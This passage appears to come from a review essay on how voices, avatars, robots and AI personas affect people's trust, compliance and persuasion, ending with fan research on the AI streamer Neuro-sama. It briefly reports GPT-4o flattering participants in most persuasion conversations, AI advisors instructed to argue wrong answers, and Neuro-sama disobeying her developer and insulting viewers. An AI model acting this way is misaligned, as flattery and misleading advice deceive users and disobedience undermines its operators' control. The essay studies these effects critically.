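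A transcript on the screen would help if listeners miss errors because they can't reread spoken words, but it would not help much if they miss them because they assume that a conversational partner is truthful. Participants in *Believing Anthropomorphism* had the text in front of them and still rated the answers as more accurate when they heard a voice, so being unable to reread is not the whole explanation. But the researchers did not vary whether the answers were right, so we don't know whether people who both read and hear an answer catch its mistakes. An experiment with a voice, a transcript and planted errors could separate the two reasons.

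### A more humanlike chatbot, without a voice or a face

Participants in these voice experiments could not have a real conversation with the system. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues allowed one in their second study, which had 2,400 participants, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The chats followed the pattern of the first study, but the researchers now varied how humanlike the chatbot's appearance and delivery were and how sociable its manner was. The humanlike version had a human emoji and a local first name such as Alex, wrote informally, used emojis and varied its speed and reply length. The machinelike version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a steady, neutral style. The sociable version was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable version kept to facts and the task.

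The version that was humanlike in both ways scored 0.386 points higher on a five-point scale of human-likeness than the version that was humanlike in neither. Either change alone produced about half that gain. People also wrote more to the most humanlike chatbot (d = 0.25), though the researchers describe this measure variously as the number of messages and as their length. The chatbot wrote more as well, so longer or more frequent messages from each side may have led to more writing from the other.

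In a trust game, participants could send the chatbot between 0 and 100 points, and they sent almost identical amounts to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002). With about 600 people in each group, the researchers could rule out a difference as large as d = 0.2, which is stronger evidence than simply failing to find an effect. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either.

This result counts heavily against the claim that making a system more humanlike automatically makes people trust it, but it covers a narrow case. Sending points to a partner is not the same as believing its answers. The conversations were about things like food, where a wrong answer does little harm. The humanlike chatbot was text with a name and an emoji, and it had no voice, moving face or fictional personality. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say that a voice or a body might provoke stronger responses,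 and that people seeking medical or financial advice might react differently.

The averages may also hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, the humanlike designs made people more inclined to use the AI again, to see it as a friend and to say that they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a humanlike appearance and delivery but an unsociable manner reduced all three. The researchers suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may expect more of them and notice when the performance is false.

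That explanation is a guess, and the pattern itself may not be real. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to detect a d of about 0.4 but not much less. The study also made 108 comparisons, covering six outcomes for three versions in six countries. At the usual significance threshold, about five would come out significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and warn against drawing firm conclusions about particular countries. A claim that characters build trust in Brazil and reduce it in Japan would need a new study designed to test it.

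### Which kind of mind people take advice from

The humanlike chatbot seemed more human, but not more intelligent, competent or conscious. Trust may depend on only some of the qualities people attribute to a machine, and anthropomorphism as a whole may be the wrong thing to measure.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After answering each question, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier human participants' answers, so it was right only about 62% of the time, as often as the participants were. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, people switched 58% of the time. The advice did not make them more accurate.

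Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, which is close to what psychologists call perceived agency, and included memory, planning and reasoning. The other ten concerned experience and included fear, happiness and guilt. ChatGPT's average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. An extra ten points of attributed intelligence was associated with an estimated increase of about three percentage points in switching. People who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard a machine with emotions as volatile or biased, at least on factual questions, but that the reverse might hold for advice on relationships or mental health.

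People who thought ChatGPT more conscious tended to report trusting it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take its advice more often. If anything, they took it a little less. Judging by the questionnaire alone, people who believe a chatbot is conscious would seem to be in danger of relying on it too much, but their behaviour in this task does not support that.

These are correlations, so the study can't show that making ChatGPT seem more intelligent would make people follow its advice more. People who know that ChatGPT is good with facts might both rate it as intelligent and take its advice. But researchers can change what people attribute to a chatbot. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) randomly showed 470 people videos that presented chatbots as machines, tools or companions, and the videos changed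 which mental capacities people attributed to chatbots. Combining such videos with an advice task like the one Colombatto and colleagues used would test whether these attributions cause people to rely on a chatbot's advice.

If they do, how intelligent a character seems matters more than how human it seems. A plain voice that recalled the dog's last three appointments might then be more persuasive than Pip with his wince, even though it would seem less human. Under the argument that starts from humanlike cues, Pip would be more persuasive.

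### Faces and bodies

Much of the older support for the argument comes from physical machines. *Believing Anthropomorphism* describes a 2014 experiment by Waytz and his colleagues in which people "drove" a self-driving car. People attributed more human traits to the car, and trusted it more, when it had the name Iris and a recorded human voice. In 2021 Eileen Roesler and colleagues pooled 78 studies of robots, with around 6,000 participants, and found that humanlike features had a moderately positive effect on people's responses overall. But most of those studies measured how people perceived the robot, and humanlike features did not improve how well people performed tasks. People can find a robot more pleasant without being more likely to believe what it tells them.

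Few studies have tested what people believe when a modern language model speaks through a body, and those studies are small. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Trust by Interface*, had 16 people look up health information using a chat page, an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and a homemade robot with a speaker inside, all of which used GPT-4. Participants asked about topics such as vitamin D, the causes of memory loss and treatments for dry eyes, and could ask follow-up questions.

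Participants trusted the information on the chat page more than the same model's information from the robot. Ratings for the speaker fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The difference between the chat page and the robot (p = 0.024) would not remain significant after a standard correction for making three comparisons, so it is only weak evidence. In interviews, participants said that they were used to looking up health information in writing, that they could go back to a written answer, and that numbered lists worked badly when spoken. The robot could not move, and the researchers thought that its voice might not have suited its body, so the result may reflect this robot's awkwardness more than the effect of embodiment.

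*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for emotional support. Ten people with psychological training played a distressed first-year student and talked to an AI that acted as a supportive peer. Each participant tried two versions of the AI, one following a structured method from therapy and one talking freely, both with a virtual human on the screen and with a voice alone. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust was 7.5 for the voice alone and 7.05 for the virtual human. Participants also rated the voice higher on how well it addressed their concerns, at 8.15 compared with 7.2.

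With ten people, gaps of this size could easily be chance. The virtual human also ran on software from Soul Machines, while the voice alone came from ChatGPT's voice mode, so the two differed in more than a face. The interviews are more useful than the averages because they show what people reacted to and how their reactions differed. One participant said that a friendly face made it easier to talk, another found the virtual human's negative expressions distressing, and a third preferred the voice alone because it let them imagine someone they trusted.

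Neither study found evidence that a body made people believe more, and in both the embodied version scored lowest. But both measured trust only by questionnaire, and neither checked whether people accepted wrong answers, which is where Gaiser and Utz found the largest effect of a voice. Experiments like these can't show whether an avatar would have the same effect or would distract people from the words altogether.

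### Changing people's minds

Unlike these experiments, *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) had people argue with a voice about something they cared about. Its 616 participants, all in the UK, rated feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far) at the beginning and end of the study. In between, most of them had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, which lasted about ten minutes on average and ran to about 1,300 words. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or gave it no position. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead of talking to an AI.

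All three kinds of conversation changed people's opinions relative to the control group. The model assigned the position that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points in that direction, and the model assigned the opposite position moved them 0.38 points the other way. The model with no assigned position moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which suggests that GPT-4o leaned that way by default.

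The experiment can't show that the voice itself persuaded people, because every conversation was spoken and the control group had no conversation at all. The difference between the groups combines the effects of GPT-4o's arguments, ten minutes of attention to the subject and the voice. The same model might have persuaded people just as well in writing. To learn what the voice added, the researchers would have needed another group to type to the model under the same instructions.

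For that comparison, the researchers would have to choose whether to match the conversations by time or by number of words. People speak faster than they type, so a ten-minute typed conversation would probably contain fewer words and fewer arguments. Matching the time would show how much more persuasive ten minutes of talking is than ten minutes of typing, while matching the number of words would come closer to showing what the sound of a voice adds, though the typed conversations would then take longer.

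Frantzi and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether GPT-4o had flattered each participant or avoided challenging them. It judged that GPT-4o had done so in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the instructions. Participants in those conversations found the AI more persuasive and more in agreement with them than other participants did, but their opinions moved no further. Because there were few other conversations to compare them with, this is weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade. It does suggest that asking people how convincing an AI was is a poor substitute for measuring whether they changed their minds.

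A face or a voice may also add less credibility than people usually fear, because people already believe plain text chatbots to a surprising degree. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with a correct answer. They then discussed five of the questions in text with an AI advisor and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some advisors to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

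People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the helpful advisor much more than on the one that was always wrong (67% against 21%). Without this feedback, people followed the advisor that was always wrong 48% of the time and the helpful one 38% of the time. The researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive without feedback, so the 10-point gap probably isn't a real difference, but people did not notice how bad the wrong advisor was.

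Even feedback did not fully protect people from a misleading advisor. In the first experiment, some participants learned four times in a row that their advisor had argued for a wrong answer. When it then disagreed with them on a question they felt unsure about, they still switched to its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% who might have switched by chance. They did so even though they rated it as less reliable and less likeable than people with a helpful advisor rated theirs.

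Researchers should judge the effect of a voice or a face against this baseline. The advisor in these experiments had no name, figure or voice, and the instructions did not say that it was an AI. People over-relied on it without the cues that are usually blamed. Removing Pip's face would therefore not make the dog owner safe, because the owner, like the participants without feedback, has no quick way to find out that the advice is wrong. Conversation itself appears to account for much of the persuasion, since advisors who could argue their case were substantially more persuasive than a message that only stated an answer.

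Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisors with human ones, who were other participants in the experiment. People accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. If resembling a human were the main source of trust, people should have accepted the human's answer more often. The humans may have been less persuasive only because they argued less fluently than a language model, which needs no face to produce a confident explanation in seconds, whether its answer is right or wrong.

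## Compliance: whether people do what an embodied system asks

Someone can follow a machine's instructions while doubting they are right. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) offered 106 people a $1 bonus for getting out of a virtual maze within 30 seconds. The bonus then shrank, reaching zero at 90 seconds. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a simulated robot guide them, and 90 did so in the first round. The robot led 30 of them straight to the exit, took another 30 on a long detour and led the last 30 to a corner with no exit, where it stopped.

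In the second round, 42 of the 60 people who had seen the robot fail chose it again, compared with 25 of the 30 who had seen it succeed. The difference could easily be due to chance. Afterwards the researchers asked whether people had trusted the robot when they made this choice, and 20 of the 42 did not say yes. Twelve of those 20 said they used it out of curiosity.

Compliance means doing what a system asks or tells one to do. People have many reasons to comply besides trust, but a researcher who recorded only behavior would have counted all 42 people as trusting the robot.

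In a second experiment, 129 other people had to leave a virtual building within 60 seconds to "survive", and were told to act as they would in a real emergency. Their choices matched their trust much more closely than in the first experiment. Only 31 of the 60 people who had seen the robot fail chose it again, compared with 29 of the 30 who had seen it succeed. Reported trust fell by 53 percentage points after a failure in both experiments, but more people acted on their distrust in the second, perhaps because surviving, even in a simulation, mattered more to them than a dollar. The second robot also looked different, with waving arms and emergency signs, so the stakes may not explain the whole change.

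### The robot in the smoke

A year earlier, the same Georgia Tech group had staged an emergency in a real building and found far more obedience (*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room, sometimes after entering the wrong room and circling it twice. While the volunteer read a magazine article with the door closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in through, marked with exit signs, was in another direction.

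In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform poorly minutes before. The team then tried worse failures on a few more people. In one version, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed into a dark room blocked by furniture, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

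Everyone followed the robot, so the main experiment can't show how much its earlier mistakes mattered. Only 13 people had seen it make mistakes. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing that, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 followed it. The mistakes may have put some people off, but clearly not most.

It is harder to explain why half the people in the virtual emergency gave up on a bad robot when nobody did in the physical experiment with smoke. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered study that repeated a real robot-guided evacuation in virtual reality. People's exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were all close to those in the real building. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that people don't take simulations seriously. A simulation can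 therefore give realistic results if it copies the situation closely.

The maze differed from the smoke study in ways that may have made it easier to refuse the robot. Maze players decided whether to use the robot on a menu screen before the clock started, and the instructions had told them that about half of people survived without it. In the smoke study, people had seconds to decide, the robot was already pointing the way, and nobody had told them their chances.

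### Reasons to obey

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure for people under time pressure, and called the result "overtrust". In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) doubt that people followed the robot because they trusted it. They point out that the researchers had asked participants whether their decision to follow the robot showed that they trusted it, which may have suggested the answer. Weerawardhana and colleagues instead asked people an open question about why they would comply.

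Participants said how they would respond to three requests. In the first, a fire alarm sounds and a robot tells you to follow it to the assembly point. In the second, a robot asks you to put your driving licence or other ID on its back. In the third, a robot says that a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and tells you to unplug its internet cable. Participants' answers may differ from what they would really do.

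In an online group of 50 people, 94% said they would follow the robot in the fire, 32% would unplug the cable and 26% would hand over their ID. Their reasons for following it often had little to do with trust. One person wrote that "my only option is to follow", and another would gamble that the robot belonged to the building because the alternative was staying in a fire.

Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that obedience is evidence of trust only when people feel both at risk and free to refuse. By this standard, the smoke experiment was a poor test of trust, because people in a fire are at risk but may not feel that they have a choice. With the cable, people had a choice but saw little danger. Only the ID request involved both risk and choice, and most people refused it.

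Participants in the smoke had an alternative, the marked exit they had walked in through minutes earlier. The argument therefore holds only if the smoke and alarm made them forget or doubt that exit. This is plausible, and other evidence suggests that people depend less on a robot when they can see another option. In a later simulation, the robot directed people one way while a crowd of animated figures ran another, and about 78% of participants followed the crowd.

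People may also obey because they assume somebody responsible is behind the robot. A volunteer in a university building has good reason to think the researchers won't let the robot lead anyone into danger. When Weerawardhana and colleagues told the online group that a specialist such as a security guard or maintenance officer had deployed the robot, the share who would hand over their ID rose from 26% to 38%, and the share who would unplug the cable rose from 32% to 44%. The share who would follow the robot in the fire hardly changed, because nearly everyone was already willing. But the reassurance made some people more suspicious. One said it would give them more confidence but added that "the robot could be lying".

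People also came up with their own reasons to trust the robots. Some who watched videos of the robots assumed that the one asking for ID was checking visitors for security, though nobody had told them so. One viewer was willing to listen because the robot resembled the clever little ones in *Star Wars*.

The same assumption could explain the results of a 2015 experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues, who invited 40 people into a house to meet a domestic robot. The robot worked properly for some visitors and made mistakes for others. It then made odd requests, such as to throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice into a plant pot. Visitors rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but Robinette and colleagues note that they still carried out its requests. Compliance depended more on what the robot asked for than on how well it had performed. A visitor may well have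 thought that the letters were props and that the researchers wanted them in the bin.

Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba studied compliance in a task where trust mattered little. In their 2013 experiment, 27 people had to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. When they tried to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. In the human's group, 86% worked to the end, compared with 46% in the robot's, though the size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only 13 or 14 people. The participants had nothing to gain from the robot being right, so trust in its competence can hardly explain why some stayed with it to the end. They may have felt that the researchers needed the data, or found it awkward to walk out on a robot that was talking to them. Denise Geiskkovitch, Cormier and others extended the work in 2016.

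The explanations make different predictions, so experiments can separate them by changing one thing and keeping the request the same.

| Reason for obeying | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | How well the robot has performed | People obey less after seeing it fail |
| Faith in the people behind it | Who seems to be responsible for the robot | People obey less when nobody reputable seems to be |
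| No better option | What else people can do | People obey less when another way out is obvious |
| Politeness | Whether the robot can notice a refusal | People obey more in front of it than out of its sight |

Salem's group varied how well the robot performed, and Cormier's group varied who gave the orders. Politeness is the hardest of the four to isolate, and the closest evidence comes from comparing a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen.

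### In the room or on a screen

In 2011 Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to follow an unusual request, to throw books in the bin, when the robot was physically present. They also kept a greater distance from it when it was in the room, as they might with a stranger.

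People complied less with the robot on video than in person, even when the researchers added three-dimensional information to the video to make its gestures clearer. The difference therefore doesn't seem to come only from viewers being unable to tell where the robot was pointing. Politeness may well explain it, since refusing is more awkward face to face, but a robot in the room might also seem more capable or more obviously part of the researchers' plan.

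*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, likewise found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen. It looked at the direction of each result but did not calculate an average effect size.

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that compared a physically present robot with a version of it on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in how humanlike the robot seemed, how strongly people felt that someone was there, or how engaged they were. The average correlations between the robot's physical presence and these responses were −0.01, −0.12 and −0.19.

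This does not show that the two kinds of robot are equivalent. For the feeling that someone was there, the confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.41 to 0.16, which includes a large effect (a correlation of −0.41 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about −0.9). Results also varied across studies far more than chance would explain, so presence may matter in some situations and not in others.

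The meta-analysis did not measure compliance either. Esterwood and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis, by Eileen Roesler and colleagues, found that physical robots did better on objective measures but not on people's own ratings. Whether someone throws away a book is an objective measure, so a robot's presence could make people more likely to comply without making it seem more human to them.

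A robot's physical presence may matter less when it gives advice than when it asks a favour. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people decided whether figures in a simulation were enemy fighters or civilians, with advice from a humanlike robot. Whether the robot was physically there or on a screen made no difference to how much people trusted its advice. This may be because disagreeing with a recommendation is less rude than refusing a request. Pip is giving advice when it tells an owner that ibuprofen is safe, but asking the owner to book a check-up today is closer to asking a favour.

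### A manner that suits the task

In 2003 Jennifer Goetz, Sara Kiesler and Aaron Powers proposed that people comply more when a robot's manner matches its task. People have little idea what an unfamiliar robot can do, so they use its appearance and behaviour as clues. In the first of three experiments, people preferred more humanlike robots for jobs that called for more social skill. In the other two, people complied more with a robot whose demeanour matched the seriousness of the task. They exercised more when the robot was serious, but complied more with a playful robot when the task was meant to be fun.

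On this view, no single personality makes a system more persuasive in general. A jokey Pip might be good at getting a child to brush the dog every evening but bad at getting an adult to drive to an emergency clinic.

Results from Weerawardhana and colleagues, who showed videos of two robots to 46 people, fit this pattern. TIAGo has a torso and broad shoulders, and the Turtlebot is a small box on wheels. In the fire scenario, 93% said they would follow TIAGo and 79% the Turtlebot. The Turtlebot did better on the other requests, persuading 38% to hand over their ID, against 25% for TIAGo, and 88% to unplug the cable, against 66%. Some people said TIAGo looked like a policeman or a guide, which helped in an emergency. Others found the Turtlebot cute and unthreatening, which helped when the request was odd but not urgent.

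The same seemed true of voices. Many participants thought an automated voice suited the fire request because it sounded serious and familiar from public announcements, but they preferred a friendly tone for the other two requests. A human voice on the wrong body could put people off. One participant was disturbed to hear a box on wheels refer to "my back".

Matching is a weak explanation when researchers apply it after seeing the results, because they can say that whichever robot did best suited the task. Goetz and colleagues avoided this by predicting the result in advance. The 2024 figures come from a convenience sample at a university, and the cable request persuaded far more people there than in the online group.

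### Avatars and chatbots with the same facts

Experiments on robots can't show what a character adds to a language model. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) came closer by randomly assigning 576 people in the US to six groups. Four groups talked aloud to an avatar: a beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson or an unnamed woman with no particular expertise. A fifth group typed to an ordinary chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The conversations were about sustainable consumption and lasted at least five minutes.

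The important comparison is between the unnamed woman, called the generic avatar, and the chatbot. Both had a neutral identity, parallel instructions and the same facts about the environmental impact of bottles, refill pouches and other packaging.

Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products at the same price in each of four categories: fruit, snacks, shampoo and soap. One product in each pair had less packaging, and participants scored a point each time they chose it, for a total of 0 to 4. The table shows how much higher each group scored than the people who had no conversation, adjusted for participants' starting scores and characteristics, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

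| | Straight after the conversation | About two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.76) | 0.66 (0.22 to 1.10) |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) | 0.45 (−0.02 to 0.92) |
| Emma Watson | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.29 (−0.18 to 0.76) |
| Generic avatar | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.26 (−0.24 to 0.76) |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) | −0.05 (−0.50 to 0.40) |

Immediately afterwards, all four avatars, but not the chatbot, had influenced people's choices. The generic avatar led people to choose about 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four than the chatbot did. The four avatars did not differ significantly from one another, so the study detected little added effect from making the avatar famous or a whale.

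People rated the generic avatar and the chatbot equally credible, at an average of 4.69 out of 7. The avatar did not significantly change their environmental attitudes. People chose differently without finding the source more believable, much like the maze players who used a robot they did not trust.

The generic avatar group saw a picture, heard a synthetic voice and spoke their replies, while the chatbot group read and typed. The pictures were static, so a moving face can't be the cause. Speaking may matter as much as listening, because someone who has said aloud that they will buy refills may feel more bound by it. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn say their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. A group that spoke to a voice with no picture would show what the picture adds, and one that typed but heard the replies would help to show what speaking adds.

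Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Even the people who had no conversation chose 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, perhaps because the first round had shown them what the task was about. Participants could please the researchers without spending anything, since the prices were equal and nobody bought the products. No group differed significantly from the people who had no conversation when asked about giving part of their study bonus to a climate cause. An avatar may therefore sway an easy choice it has just discussed with people without making them more willing to give up money.

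Only 287 people returned for the later measurement, about 50 in each group, and the generic avatar's advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero. The whale was the only character whose advantage remained significant, but it did not significantly outperform the other avatars. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.6 or larger, so the generic avatar may still have a modest lasting effect.

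The follow-up also doesn't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts, because participants could talk to their assigned system again between the two main sessions, and a software fault lost many of the records from that extra session. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn therefore treat the two-month figures as the effect of the whole sequence of sessions.

In other work, the same researchers report that when people talked to an AI version of their own future self, the text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects on the main outcomes. The shopping result may therefore not apply to avatars in general, and may depend on the task, which asked people to make a simple choice minutes after a conversation about that choice.

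## Make-believe: how audiences treat AI streamers

The compliance experiments had participants interact with a character for a few minutes, whereas fans of AI streamers seek a character out, spend hours a week with it and sometimes pay to get its attention. The best known is Neuro-sama, an animated girl who plays video games, sings and banters with a live audience on the streaming site Twitch. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that during a record-breaking broadcast on 23 December 2025, she asked the programmer who created her, "Do you think I'll ever be real?"

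Many of her fans call her their daughter, though they know she is a program because the programmer often repairs her code on air. Her audience is therefore a good group for studying whether people who treat a machine as a person also believe it is one.

### A performer with nobody inside

A VTuber, short for "virtual YouTuber", is a streamer who appears as an animated avatar, usually drawn in the style of Japanese cartoons. Software tracks a human performer's face and moves the avatar's face to match. Fans call the performer the *nakanohito*, Japanese for "the person inside". The first VTuber, Kizuna AI, appeared in late 2016 and, despite her name, was played by a human. Tens of thousands of VTubers now have an active following. VTubers make up 31 of the 50 YouTubers who have earned the most from viewers' paid messages (Wei, He and Tyson, 2025, *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?*).

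The audience of an ordinary VTuber keeps track of both a character and the person performing it, and the character's career can end because of the performer. Uruha Rushia earned more from paid messages than any other VTuber, but her career ended mainly because viewers learned that her performer had a boyfriend. Kizuna AI's career ended largely because several performers began to share her avatar.

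Neuro-sama is a VTuber whose words, voice and movements come from AI models rather than a human performer. A British programmer known as Vedal started the project in 2018 as a neural network that played the rhythm game osu!, and relaunched it on Twitch as a VTuber in December 2022. In March 2023 he added a clone called Evil Neuro, now portrayed as a twin sister who says nastier things. Vedal often joins the stream as a small green turtle sitting on one of the twins' heads. Researchers and fans call Neuro-sama "she", which suits the character but not the software.

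In January 2026 Neuro-sama passed 160,000 active subscriptions, more than any other streamer on Twitch, according to Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026). Fewer people than that chose to pay for her, because viewers can buy subscriptions for one another and did so in bulk during the record broadcast.

### What "daughter" could mean

A fan who calls Neuro-sama a daughter might believe it, might be playing, or might only be expressing fondness. A fan who believes it thinks she really has something like a child's mind, even after the stream ends. A fan who is playing treats her as a daughter within a game they know to be a game. Either fan may also feel affection for her.

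The philosopher Kendall Walton explained make-believe using the example of children who agree to treat tree stumps as bears. A child who runs from a stump feels a real thrill but doesn't believe there is a bear, and wouldn't ask a parent to call the police. Strong feelings are therefore poor evidence of belief. We can learn more from how people act when playing along would mean losing something, or from how they answer a plain question outside the game.

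Some philosophers, known as fictionalists, think conversations with chatbots are generally a form of make-believe. Krueger and Roberts (2024) argue in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* that people pretend the system has a life of its own, which includes imagining what it does while nobody is looking. Neuro-sama's fans do a lot of this when they discuss how she feels about being shut down after a stream.

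*Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) separates two fictionalist claims about AI systems that imitate people who have died. One is that users are pretending, and the other is that pretending is the healthiest way to use such a system. The first claim is psychological, so it could be true of most people and false of some. Researchers can test it with interviews and comments from Neuro-sama's audience.

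### What fans say and what they type

*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 fans of the AI streamer Neuro-sama and interviewed 12. The researchers recruited mostly through fan groups on Discord and the Chinese messaging service QQ, and raffled off three Neuro-sama plush toys as a reward. More than half of respondents watched her almost every day, so the survey describes devoted fans rather than casual viewers.

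About 99% of them said they liked her, and 98% said her streams were comforting. More than half felt a little sad or sympathetic when she had technical trouble or viewers tricked her.

The survey then asked which descriptions of their "relationship" with her "feel most accurate", and fans could tick as many as they liked.

| Description | Share of fans who ticked it |
|---|---|
| A tech project by a talented developer | 72% |
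| A virtual friend | 70% |
| A digital daughter to care for | 69% |
| A program to test and explore | 45% |

Since 72% and 69% add up to 141%, at least 41% of the fans must have described her as both a tech project and a daughter. They evidently saw no conflict between the two. Ye and colleagues conclude that fans accept the technical facts and choose to relate to her through human roles.

They also infer from the 45% that more than half of fans reject treating her as something to test, but the question doesn't support that. A fan may be sure that she is a program with unknown limits and still not think of that as their relationship with her. For the same reason, the 69% isn't a count of people who believe she is a child. The 28% who left "tech project" blank also knew she was an AI, because one of the survey's first questions had called her "the AI-driven VTuber".

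The interviews came closer to asking about belief, since the researchers wanted to know whether fans thought her emotions were "real". Some fans thought she had emotions like a person's, some leaned towards thinking she had some, some thought rationally that she had none but felt as though she did, and others thought she had none. The researchers recorded the fans' own feelings separately, and these ranged from no emotional investment to feelings stronger than those they had for real people. Interviews with twelve keen fans can't show how common each view is, but they do show that fans who agree she is an AI can disagree about whether she feels anything.

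Several fans thought Neuro-sama was more authentic because no human performs her. A human VTuber can slip out of character, quit or have a scandal. One interviewee said that Neuro-sama's virtuality makes her "a complete role-play that never breaks character". Ye and colleagues call the result a transparent parasocial relationship, meaning a one-sided bond with a media figure that fans know is artificial and like partly for that reason.

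To compare what viewers said with how they behaved, the researchers collected chat logs from 20 to 23 hours of streams each for Neuro-sama and two human VTubers, Filian and Camila, whose shows are similarly lively and talkative. A language model sorted the messages into categories, and its choices agreed well with a human's. Simple reactions such as "lol" dominated the human VTubers' chats, while questions and commands were the largest category in Neuro-sama's, at 26%, slightly ahead of reactions.

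The paid messages, which the site displays prominently, differed more. About 85% of those sent to Neuro-sama tried to steer the stream by asking her something new or telling her to do something. More than half of those sent to the human VTubers responded to what the streamer was already doing. Neuro-sama received about 41 paid messages an hour, compared with about 12 for each of the others.

Asked for their one or two main motives, 81% of fans who had paid chose affection for her and 77% chose support for Vedal. These motives are warmer than the messages might suggest, but they are compatible with them, because viewers get to spend a moment with her by asking an odd question, much as an aunt might ask a small child odd questions to hear the answers.

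Viewers may question Neuro-sama more than human VTubers because they know she is a machine, but the difference could also come from the format. Replying to the chat is much of what she does, so a question is likely to get a performance, while a human streamer can fill an hour with stories. The study includes only two human VTubers for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of being an AI from differences in style or audience. It also doesn't show whether playful questions reveal much about a system's limits.

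### Errors and insults as personality

Wei and colleagues studied what people write about Neuro-sama of their own accord, using 108,000 posts and comments from Reddit and 136,000 comments from her official YouTube channel, dated January 2023 to May 2025. A language model picked out the comments relevant to each research question, software grouped them by topic, and the researchers sorted the topics by hand.

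About 15% of the Reddit material and 12% of the YouTube comments were about behaviour that would count as a fault in most AI systems, such as forgetting things, rambling, ignoring instructions and being rude. Viewers mostly enjoyed it and explained it as part of her character. When she disobeyed Vedal, they called it teenage rebellion. When she repeated words, some saw an unloved child seeking attention. After she got a simple sum wrong, a fan called "10 + 9 = 21" her "anti-fake mark".

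Viewers also took Neuro-sama's insults lightly. About a fifth of the comments about bad behaviour concerned swearing and rudeness, and commenters usually thought that only "a fool getting triggered by AI" would take offence. Audiences also forgive a lot of rudeness from human VTubers because they see it as part of the act. But a person with opinions is still behind that act, and subjects such as racism remain off limits. Wei and colleagues think audiences forgive Neuro-sama more because her words express nobody's views.

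The community therefore explains her insults by saying she is a machine and her disobedience by saying she is a teenager. People who literally believed she was one or the other would have trouble accepting both explanations, whereas people playing a game can pick whichever is more fun. This would be better evidence of make-believe if the same people gave both explanations, but the study counted comments and did not track who wrote them.

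Fans also make up part of the story. Evil Neuro appears on stream less often than her sister, so fans decided that she was the unloved child and that this had made her twisted. Among comments about the twins' personalities, 31% on Reddit and 16% on YouTube assumed traits that came from the community rather than from Vedal. He has sometimes adopted popular inventions, such as Evil Neuro's promotion from clone to sister. People who invent a backstory together generally know that it is made up, but someone who arrives later might take it for fact.

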